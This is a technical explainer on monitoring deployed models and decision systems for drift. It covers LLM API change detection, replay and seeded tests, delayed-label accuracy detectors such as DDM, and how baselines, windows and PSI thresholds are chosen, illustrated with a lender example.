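Another approach is to choose prompts whose answers reveal even a tiny change to the model. At temperature zero, most prompts have one first token that is clearly the most likely, and a slight change to the model doesn't affect that. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. They send each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Rounding noise determines which token is returned on each request, so the answers vary even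 when the model stays the same. After a small change to the model, one token tends to be returned every time.

The test uses several prompts because the answers to a single prompt can easily match by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt all match one time in four, but with five such prompts, all five sets match only about one time in 1,000. The published design uses five prompts with three answers each, and compares them with 50 stored answers per prompt. In tests on deliberately altered models, it scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, against 61% for the best other method that had a similar cost and also used only the text of the answers.

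They then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight services met that condition. A provider's public notice confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method doesn't work on every service, since a search of 131 found suitable prompts on at most 78%.

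Some providers also return the model's probabilities for its top tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services for more than four months. They averaged the logarithm of each token's probability over 24 requests and compared it with the average for the next 24. Because these numbers also fluctuate, they flagged a change only when the difference exceeded that service's recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also greater than 1.0, which corresponds to a typical token's probability changing by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable.

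Nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The strict threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it must also have excluded smaller changes.

Even when a change is confirmed, it may be in something other than the model. When the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, almost every check of one model at another provider, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's own developer had triggered none. When a service varies so much that the alarms are nearly constant, the monitor's owner can't use them to notice when something new goes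 wrong.

### Changes that should not matter

A decision shouldn't depend on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question or the order in which a loan applicant lists their debts. A monitor can test this by changing the order and measuring how often the decision flips. Suppose a model answers 200 questions twice, with the options reversed the second time, and chooses a different option in 30 cases. The flip rate is 15%. If 8 answers change when the model repeats the questions with the options in their original order, ordinary randomness accounts for about 4 percentage points and the reordering for about 11.

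For detecting drift, the trend in this rate matters more than its level. A rise from 15% to 25% after an update would mean the model had become more sensitive to irrelevant details, and a monitor could detect that rise without access to the correct answers.

Details that look harmless can have large effects. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that flag harmful requests from a language model's internal activity, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers changed only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. Across 25 other dates, probes on the first 14 layers still flagged between 0.6% and 1.3% of harmless prompts on average, but probes on deeper layers shifted considerably. If a team sets its thresholds using one date, its false-alarm rate could therefore change on other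 days even if nothing else does.

The same sensitivity complicates replay tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to detect whether a reseller has secretly substituted a cheaper model. The test sends each of five prompts 50 times, asking the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it makes each choice with stored results from the official service. It detected almost all of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. A test cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced.

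They then kept the model and changed only the settings around it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of tests with a neutral system prompt or another minor change. DeepSeek Flash passed no more than 1% when told, for example, to answer in lower case or use a particular data format. Those failures would be false alarms to a customer checking for a swapped model, but a customer whose software breaks when the format changes would want the alarm.

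### Has the decision rule changed?

Replay needs access to the system, which an outside auditor may not have. The auditor can instead learn the system's rule from its past decisions and check whether the rule still predicts new ones. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023), in *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, use the example of a bank that gives loan applications a normal check up to 80,000 and an extensive check above that, until a new regulation lowers the limit to 50,000. Their software learns the original rule from the bank's records as a decision tree. It then monitors how accurately the tree predicts new decisions, how often each branch occurs and whether the input data have changed.

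Suppose the share of normal checks falls from 70% to 60%. The total-variation distance between the old and new shares is 0.1, whether the rule or the applicants changed. If the limit fell and the applicants stayed the same, 10% of applications must lie between 50,000 and 80,000, and the old rule now predicts only 90% of decisions correctly. If the limit stayed the same and customers began asking for larger loans, the old rule still predicts every decision correctly. The agreement rate between the old rule and the new decisions therefore distinguishes a changed rule from changed applicants. In practice, though, a learned rule is never perfect, so a shift towards unusual applicants may lower its accuracy even when the real rule is the same.

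An auditor who can't observe the inputs has a harder task. In *The Case for Temporal Transparency*, Ferreira, Zafar and Gummadi (2016) looked for policy changes in New York's stop-question-and-frisk programme, in which police officers stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The police recorded the people they stopped but not those they saw and let pass, so the records couldn't reveal the full rule for deciding whom to stop. The researchers instead assumed that the pedestrian population was fairly stable, so a lasting shift in the number of stops would be a sign of a policy change.

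They counted the stops per day in the public records of all stops from 2006 to 2013. After removing outliers and smoothing the counts, they applied a Bayesian changepoint method. This method divides the series into periods, each with its own typical level and spread, and searches for the number and dates of breaks that best explain the data. They set a minimum length for each period so that brief disturbances would not count as changes in policy.

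The method found 31 breaks, which the researchers sorted by hand. Sixteen were seasonal dips in summer and winter or the recoveries from them, and six coincided with unusual events. On October 29, 2012, as Hurricane Sandy hit, police made 193 stops, compared with an average of 1,147 a day in the previous week. The researchers attributed the other nine to policy. One matched a change the police had announced, which took effect in March 2012. Three unannounced breaks in 2013, during a mayoral campaign and a court case over the programme, cut stops to about a tenth of their level at the start of the year.

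Some of the nine breaks are stronger evidence of policy changes than others. The researchers attributed most of them to policy by ruling out other causes, so a break with a cause they hadn't thought of would also be counted as policy. The 2013 breaks are more convincing because the share of stops that led to an arrest changed at around the same dates. A drop in the number of people on the streets would reduce stops but have no obvious effect on that share. If each break had raised an alarm, at least 22 of the 31 alarms (71%) would have been unrelated to policy. The method also needed the complete series, so it could date past changes but could not detect changes as they happened.

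### Consistently wrong, or inconsistent for a good reason

A system that declines every applicant has a flip rate of zero. It agrees with its past decisions, ignores irrelevant details and follows a stable rule. High consistency shows only that the system is still doing what it did before, so if the baseline contains a mistake, a consistency check will pass decisions that repeat it.

A correct update can also look like a failure. Suppose the lender discovers that its model has been wrongly declining people with two part-time jobs, and fixes it. When the lender replays 1,000 old applications, 60 decisions change and agreement falls to 94%. A faulty update that wrongly declined 60 good applicants would give the same figure. The lender has to examine the 60 changed cases to find out which has happened, but that is far less work than reviewing all 1,000. If it replays the applications before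 installing a planned update, it can do this review before any customer is affected.

After each alarm, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues adopts the new behaviour as its baseline. This prevents one change from causing an alarm at every later check, but a harmful change also becomes the baseline unless someone investigates the first alarm.

AI agents that remember earlier work pose a further problem for replay. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with such a memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. An agent that handles a stored task differently in March than in February may have learned something useful, picked up a bad habit or received a new model. Replaying the task with a saved copy of February's memory would show whether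 the model had changed, but would not test the agent now in use.

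## Can a fall in accuracy serve as an alarm when true outcomes arrive late?

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be right, is the most direct sign that a system has got worse. A change in entropy or consistency doesn't always mean the decisions have got worse, and decisions can get worse without either measure changing. But to compute accuracy, the lender needs the right answer for each case, called its label. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid.

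### Labels that come late or never

*A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) describes a Brazilian financial institution that classed a customer as bad if a payment ran at least 60 days late during the first year. This rule can identify some bad loans within months, but it can't class a loan as good until the year is over. By then, the lender's system would have made another 365,000 decisions.

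Card fraud is discovered sooner, often within days or weeks. The usual label is a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the cardholder must first notice the fraud and dispute the payment.

A label delay matters more when the situation is changing quickly. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the length of the drift. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive while the situation they describe still largely holds, but at a ratio of 2, that situation has gone before its first labels arrive. A lender that waits one year for outcomes has a ratio of 2 during a six-month shift in the economy.

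*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that late labels can delay or prevent an alarm. In its simulated data, a classifier's precision falls from 0.78 to below 0.70, and the alarm sounds when precision is more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began, and with a one-week delay it sounded several steps later. With a one-month delay it never sounded, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any labels had arrived by the end.

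The lender can shorten the wait by comparing loans at the same age. If 2% of borrowers usually miss a payment within three months, but 4% of March's borrowers have done so, the lender has a warning nine months before the final figures. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that such extrapolation assumes a stable reporting pattern. If a bank's new app prompted customers to report fraud sooner, early reports would rise even if fraud hadn't increased.

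The lender never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid, no matter how long it waits. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* distinguishes this problem from simple delay. Measured accuracy is only out of date if labels are late for reasons unrelated to the decision or the outcome, but it is biased if the system's decision determines which labels arrive.

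This bias can hide an error completely. The payroll fault made the system decline creditworthy people, who then had no loan to repay, so the mistake would never show up in repayment records. The lender could detect such mistakes by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would have declined. Approving two a day would yield about 700 outcomes a year, but would also lead to some extra defaults.

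### When the target is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent and a filter flags 200 payments, including 80 of the frauds. Its detection rate, the share of frauds it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are frauds, is 40%. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%.

Then the fraudsters change tactics, and the filter catches only 40 frauds while still flagging 120 honest payments. The detection rate halves to 40% and precision drops to 25%. Accuracy falls only to 98.2%, and a filter that flagged nothing would score 99%.

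The bank usually learns precision first, because investigators check flagged payments. But *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators have time to check only some of the alerts, and that the bank learns of unflagged fraud only if customers report it. Some customers rarely read their statements, so a fall in the detection rate can go unnoticed for longer than a fall in precision. Precision is also an ambiguous signal, because it falls when fraud becomes rarer, even if the filter is as good as before.

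Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) note in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of monitoring research, that overall accuracy can also hide a system's failure on a small group. If accuracy drops from 95% to 55% for the 5% of applicants with two part-time jobs, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

### What 100 reviews a day can detect

The lender can get quick labels by having staff review a random sample of decisions. Suppose they review 100 a day and normally agree with 95. The standard error of the daily figure is

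√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

An alarm limit three standard errors below the baseline is about 88.5%, so 12 or more errors in a day raise an alarm. If true accuracy falls to 90%, a typical day has 10 errors and no alarm. Measured accuracy falls below the limit on only about 30% of days, so the average wait for an alarm is a little over three days.

Reviewing 400 cases a day would raise the limit to 91.7% and the daily chance of detecting the fall to about 86%, for four times the staff. Pooling several days' reviews also narrows the error, without extra staff:

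| Reviews pooled | Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm (accuracy still 95%) | Chance of an alarm at 93% | Chance of an alarm at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 day) | 88.5% | 0.4% | 5% | 30% |
| 500 (5 days) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 21% | 94% |
| 2,000 (20 days) | 93.5% | 0.2% | 82% | Almost 100% |

Pooling speeds up detection of the fall to 90% by less than the table suggests. At least one of five separate daily checks would catch it about 83% of the time, often before the fifth day. But the daily checks have a 2% chance of a false alarm over those five days, compared with 0.3% for the pooled check. To detect the smaller fall to 93%, the lender needs roughly a month of reviews.

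These reviews measure how often the system agrees with staff, not how often it is right about repayment. A reviewer who has the payslip would spot the payroll fault. But after a rise in interest rates, staff who still apply last year's rules would approve the same risky borrowers as the system, and measured accuracy would stay at 95%.

### DDM, an early error-rate detector

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, uses every labelled case so far instead of a fixed window. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for models that keep learning, whose error rate should fall or level off as long as the data stay the same. It works as follows:

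1. After case i, compute the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Store the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, and start saving cases.
4. Declare drift when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3s_min, and train a new model on the cases saved since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

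Suppose the lender's staff have reviewed 1,000 decisions and found 50 errors, the best record so far. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is 0.69%, so the warning level is 6.4% and the drift level is 7.1%. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the warning comes after about 160 more reviews and the drift signal after about 400, or four days.

A long record of accurate decisions slows the detector, because old successes dilute new errors. After 10,000 reviews with the same 5% error rate, the detector would take about 960 more reviews to signal drift.

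Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with three kinds of model. On one dataset, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. Simple linear models gained little and did slightly worse on three of the eight datasets. They also used DDM to select training data for predicting electricity prices in New South Wales. The resulting model had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day, against 18.7% for one trained on all the data. A search that used the test answers to choose the best of 134 training periods also reached 10.4%. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift was expected, DDM raised no alarm.

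In all these tests, the right answer arrived just after each decision. If loan outcomes took a year to arrive, a system might decide the same 400 cases in less than a day, but the signal would still come a year late.

### Tracking risk with a limit on false alarms

DDM's levels don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate when someone checks them after every case. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that does guarantee one. The test monitors risk, the average of a chosen loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The user also sets a tolerance for increases in risk, so that a change in the applicants raises an alarm only if it makes the decisions noticeably worse.

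The test first uses labelled baseline cases to calculate an upper bound on the normal risk. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. The alarm sounds when

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

The lower bound can be checked after every label. If the average risk never exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. This guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it holds however the data change. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate it.

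Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Images with a shifted digit consistently raised an alarm, although people would find these the easiest to read. Blurred images and images with zigzag lines did not consistently raise one. A monitor of the inputs alone could have flagged all three changes without showing which one mattered.

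Averaging from the start makes the test slow to react to late changes. Suppose the lender's error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of two points. The average takes 67 days to pass 7%, even before any allowance for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a fresh test at every step and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related design, the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

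A second model can supplement scarce labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let such a model guess the labels of many cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

risk = guessed error rate on unlabelled cases + (true − guessed error rate on labelled cases)

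Suppose the guesses imply an 8% error rate on 1,500 unreviewed applications. On 100 reviewed applications, the guesses imply 7%, but staff find 10%. The guesses were 3 points too low on the reviewed applications, so the corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 7) = 11%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, because the true labels correct the errors in the guesses on average.

Adding guessed labels sped up detection modestly. With one true label and 15 guessed ones per step, the method detected a language model's decline at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. A stronger labelling model brought the alarm forward to about step 450, but the risk had already passed the limit at step 280. Most of the tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen these delays.

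### Estimating errors without outcomes

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, by Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan (2024), presents a monitor designed to work without new labels. A second model, trained on old labelled cases, estimates how large the first model's error will be on each input. These estimates are often poor, so the monitor uses them only to sort cases into likely high and low errors. It sounds an alarm when the share of likely high errors rises too far above the baseline.

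The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases the second model wrongly marks as high-error does not, on average, grow after deployment. The lender couldn't verify this without labels, though Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests.

On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also trained income classifiers on US census data from individual states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected only 48% of harmful shifts there, but the test counted any rise in error as harmful, however small. Under 2% of its alarms were false.

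Another way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's own probabilities. If the lender's model assigns its predictions an average probability of 95%, and its probabilities have been accurate in the past, about 95% of its predictions should be right. But under concept drift, the probabilities can stay just as high while more of the predictions turn out wrong. Solozobov notes that such estimates then usually overstate performance.

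### Why unchanged inputs hide concept drift

Solozobov's April 2026 study tested what label-free monitors can detect while outcomes are missing. It used a public dataset of 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, made over 182 days. A simple classifier trained on the first 30 days scored the payments in five later 30-day windows. Three kinds of monitor tracked the classifier's scores, inputs and uncertainty. The study combined these monitors with the age and completeness of the available labels into one index.

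Solozobov then altered the later windows in three ways and counted a detection if the index fell more than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered window.

| Change | Inputs | Labels | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Growing noise in three inputs | Unchanged | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | Growing noise | 3% to 30% flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift with class-prior shift | Unchanged | Growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0 of 5 |

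The last result follows from the design, because the classifier received the same payments as before and so produced the same scores and uncertainty. Only the labels differed, and the monitors didn't use them, so a more sensitive threshold would have made no difference. In the final window, the relabelling had cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%, yet the index was still 0.294, the same as without drift. The version of the index calculated with true labels had fallen to 0.008.

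The two perfect scores are weaker evidence about live use. By the last window, the noise was 2 times each altered input's normal standard deviation in the covariate test and 1.5 times in the mixed one. A bank also has no unaltered copy of the same month to compare with, so it would have to separate drift from ordinary changes between months. The study therefore doesn't show how often these monitors would raise false alarms.

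Real concept drift often changes the inputs as well, which a monitor may detect without labels. Fraudsters who imitate honest customers try to avoid causing such a change, so the bank still needs some true labels.

### Spending a limited number of reviews

A change in the inputs can help decide when to buy labels, but it can't show whether the decisions have got worse. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of an income classifier trained on data from California. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the classifier's error rate fell from about 17% to 15% in DC and rose to 28% in South Dakota.

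Cao's method therefore starts intensive labelling when the inputs shift, but bases the alarm only on the labels. This avoids a delay that affects any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to label. If a monitor labels every 100th case and a change comes just after a check, 99 cases go unlabelled before the next check. If a share b of cases is labelled in normal times, the worst-case wait is about 1/b cases, and the monitor must then collect enough errors to justify an alarm.

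Cao compared the approaches on predicting people's income and travel time from census data. For income, with 0.2% of cases labelled in normal times, the input trigger detected harmful shifts after 1,245 to 2,230 cases on average. The best rule based on past labels took at least 12 times as long. The lender reviews 100 of every 1,000 decisions, so it waits only about ten cases for the next review and will find it harder to collect enough errors.

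When only the right answers changed in the travel-time task, the input trigger, with the same 0.2% budget, missed the change in all 500 simulated runs, each 200,000 cases long. A rule based on past labels missed it in two runs, and a combination of the two methods missed it in 49. The combination was almost as fast as the input trigger when inputs did shift, so it is the safer choice for a lender that doesn't know which kind of drift to expect.

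The trigger requests many labels even when a shift is harmless. In DC, where the classifier had improved, the trigger requested labels for more than 99.7% of cases. If the lender's new young applicants turned out to be good borrowers, its reviewers could face nearly 1,000 cases a day instead of 100. A daily cap would limit their workload but also slow the response to a harmful shift.

### Seeded test cases

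A seeded test case is an artificial case with a known right answer that staff insert into the decision stream. Like a replayed case, it shows whether a decision has changed, but it also shows immediately whether the decision is right.

Seeding is especially useful for rare targets. A random sample of 100 payments contains one fraud on average, so it gives almost no information about the detection rate. If the bank inserts 50 artificial frauds a day and the filter normally catches 80% of them, an alarm limit set three standard errors below that rate is about 63%. A fall to 40% would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

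But the result applies only to frauds like the seeded ones. The filter could miss a new kind of fraud while the seeded detection rate stayed at 80%. Seeded loan applications similarly provide little evidence about kinds of applicants that nobody thought to include. The seeded applications also have to enter through the same data feeds as real ones. If staff typed the correct annual income straight into the lender's database, the test would bypass the payroll fault.

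The known answers can also go out of date. Suppose the test treats approval as the correct decision for a seeded applicant with a £30,000 income and moderate debts. After interest rates rise, similar people may start to default, but the system will still pass the test if it approves this applicant. A corrected system that rejected the applicant would fail. Someone has to keep revising the answers, and for loans that again requires repayment records.

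## How are the baseline, the window and the alarm threshold chosen?

The lender's monitor compares approvals from one day (the window) with those from sixty ordinary days (the baseline). It raises an alarm if that day's approvals fall outside the range from 650 to 750 (the threshold). The designer chose all three, but the threshold has to be chosen last because it must allow for how much the statistic varies when nothing is wrong.

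### What goes into the baseline

A baseline can come from the data used to build the model or from recent live operation. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends training data for checks on inputs and validation data for checks on predictions. The lender uses live records because its mix of decisions depends on its cut-offs and on who applies, as well as on the model.

Live records used as a baseline may already contain the fault that monitoring is meant to detect. Suppose the payroll fault had been running for the last ten of the sixty days. The average would be 677 approvals a day, and the standard deviation would be about 54 instead of 15. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the average would run from 514 to 839, so another day with 560 approvals would not trigger an alarm.

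The usual safeguard, which *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes, is to chart the baseline itself first and check whether the process was stable at the time. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, explain a way of calculating the limits that a long fault does little to distort. It uses the moving range, which is the absolute difference between one day's value and the next:

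standard deviation ≈ average moving range / 1.128

In the lender's contaminated baseline, the fault adds only one large jump to the 59 differences. The limits are about 627 and 726, and all ten faulty days and perhaps two ordinary ones fall outside them. The lender can then investigate, remove the faulty days and recalculate the limits. But if the fault had been present on all sixty days, the chart would look stable.

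The baseline also has to cover regular variation over time. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends including peak and off-peak periods and seasonal variation. But pooling these periods into one baseline can hide faults. If the lender approved 72% of applicants on weekdays and 65% at weekends, the average would still be 70%, and the present limits would raise an alarm on about half of all weekend days. Limits based on the pooled spread of daily counts would avoid that, but they would run from about 596 to 804 approvals. A Tuesday with 640 approvals would then raise no alarm, although it is more than five standard deviations below a normal weekday. Separate weekday and weekend baselines avoid both the false alarms and the missed fault.

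The window can also exclude weekends. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a monitor that runs on Monday afternoons with a five-day window ending two days earlier. It says this window ends on Friday, but two days before Monday is Saturday, so the window includes most of Saturday. A monitor that did exclude weekends would miss any fault that occurred only on weekends.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

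A frozen baseline stays the same until someone replaces it, while a rolling one always covers the most recent period. Suppose the lender's daily approvals fall by one each day, from 700 to 600 over 100 days, and the alarm limits are 50 above and below the baseline average. With a frozen baseline, the daily chance of an alarm reaches one half by day 50. A rolling baseline of the previous 30 days falls with the approvals and stays only about 15 above them, so the daily chance of an alarm is only one or two in a hundred, however far approvals fall.

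By contrast, if approvals fell to 640 for a harmless reason and stayed there, the frozen baseline would raise an alarm on most days until someone replaced it. The lender can run both, using the rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow ones. It should also keep a gap between a rolling baseline and the current window, or the start of a fault will soon enter the baseline. Microsoft's default puts the end of the baseline two window lengths before the check.

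Some software can switch between updating the baseline and keeping it fixed. Nokia's *What is a baseline?* describes a network monitor that learns a weekly pattern and lets the operator pause the learning. For a count of errors such as lost data packets, the operator can pause learning after an error-free week, which fixes the expected number at zero.

### How much data the baseline needs

Even a clean baseline is only a sample of normal behaviour. Anhøj and colleagues warn that control limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) notes that control charts with estimated limits can behave differently from how they were designed to.

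The lender's sixty days of data are enough to estimate the average daily count well, but the estimated standard deviation will typically be wrong by about 9%. Alarm limits set three standard deviations from the average should give one false alarm every 370 days. If the estimated standard deviation is 9% too low, they give one about every 155 days, and if it is 9% too high, about every 950 days.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied the same problem for a CUSUM, a running total of deviations from the baseline that triggers an alarm when it grows too large. They set the threshold so that a false alarm would occur after 100 observations on average. Errors in estimating the baseline mean changed that figure substantially, even with 1,000 past observations. By a standard approximation, an estimate one standard error too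 low would reduce the average time to a false alarm from 100 observations to about 86 if the estimate came from 1,000 past observations, and to about 64 if it came from 100.

Adjusting the threshold until the wait for a false alarm averages 100 observations over all possible baselines does not protect the lender, which has only one baseline and may be unlucky with it. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this adjustment made early false alarms slightly more common, because a few baselines with very long waits pull up the average. Gandy and Kvaløy instead draw many artificial baselines from the past data, sampling with replacement. For each one, they compare the threshold calculated from it with the threshold it would need if the original data were the true distribution. They then raise the real threshold enough to cover 90% of these errors. About nine users in ten will then wait at least 100 observations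 on average for a false alarm, and real changes take only modestly longer to detect.

### How long the window should be

For the lender's decision-mix entropy, whose standard error is about 1.01/√n bits, limits of three standard errors are 0.30 bits either side of normal for 100 decisions and 0.10 bits for 1,000. The payroll fault raised entropy by 0.19 bits. The table gives approximate results for back-to-back windows, if the fault begins at the start of one:

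| Decisions per window | Limits (bits) | Chance that one window catches the fault | Average decisions until the alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.30 | 6% | 1,700 | 37 days |
| 250 | ±0.19 | 48% | 520 | 93 days |
| 500 | ±0.14 | 95% | 530 | 185 days |
| 1,000 | ±0.10 | Almost 100% | 1,000 | 370 days |

The shortest window is the slowest to catch this fault and gives the most false alarms. Windows of 500 decisions catch it as quickly as windows of 250, with half the false alarms. The best length depends on the size of the fault. A fault half as large needs a window about four times as long, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of decisions.

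If the window is a fixed period, such as a day or a month, the limits must change with the number of cases in it. Anhøj and colleagues charted monthly average blood-sugar results at a clinic for children with diabetes. April 2020 fell outside fixed limits, but few children visited during that first month of lockdown in Denmark, so the average was less precise. April fell within the limits once they took the number of patients into account.

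Windows must be longer when the relevant cases are rare. If a share p of cases is rare, a window of W independent cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^W. With 1% fraud, 37% of windows of 100 payments contain no fraud, so the detection rate is undefined in those windows. Reducing that share to 1% takes windows of 459 payments. Windows without rare cases are more common when those cases arrive in clusters. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* simulated clustered rare classes that made up about 8% of cases. Under the formula, fewer than 1% of 60-case windows would contain none, but 57.6% did.

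A monitor can also use an average that gradually gives older decisions less weight, instead of a window with a fixed cutoff. If each new decision multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.98, the average is about as precise as that of a 99-decision window. It also avoids the sudden jump that occurs when an old burst drops out of a window.

### The population stability index and its cut-offs

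The easiest way to set a threshold is to copy a customary one. In banking, the usual statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the current shares p1 to pK differ from the baseline shares q1 to qK:

PSI = (p1 − q1) ln(p1/q1) + … + (pK − qK) ln(pK/qK)

The population stability index equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence in one direction plus the divergence in the other, using natural logarithms. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no important change, and a value above 0.25 (0.2 in some versions) means a major one.

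On the day of the payroll fault, the lender's PSI was 0.097. Under the usual rule, that counts as no important change, even though the number of approvals was almost ten standard deviations below normal.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, the earliest reference to the index that they found. Lewis did not link the numbers to a particular amount of harm or to chance variation. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* both give a threshold of 0.2 as a rule of thumb without deriving it.

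When nothing has changed and the baseline is very large, chance alone gives n × PSI an approximately chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so the average PSI is (K − 1)/n. If the baseline is itself a sample of m cases, 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/m, so a baseline the same size as the window doubles the average. For the lender's three decisions and 1,000 applications, with a very large baseline, the average is 0.002, and PSI exceeds 0.015 by chance on about one normal day in 2,000.

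With ten categories, 5% of samples from an unchanged population have a PSI above about 16.9 divided by the number of cases, which is 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.017 for 1,000. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) simulated a million such samples at each of four sizes from 1,000 to a million cases, and none had a PSI as high as 0.1. When nothing has changed, PSI falls as sample size increases, although Minitab suggests that larger samples may need higher thresholds because PSI tends to rise with sample size.

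The PSI also depends on how customers are grouped. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten risk groups each held 10% of customers and now alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, a major change by the customary rule. Merging neighbouring pairs into five groups reduces it to exactly zero.

A fixed cut-off does have one advantage in that it measures the size of a change, whereas a significance test with enough data will flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) show in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15% when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%.

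Potgieter and colleagues therefore set a tolerance first, such as five percentage points in any category, and test whether the change exceeds it. If the lender accepted a two-point fall in approvals, its lower limit would be about 636, which is three standard errors below 680 instead of below 700.

### Thresholds from the lender's own data

*Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) gives the standard result that 99.73% of independent, normally distributed values fall inside Shewhart's three-sigma limits. For the lender's approvals, these limits would be about 657 and 743.

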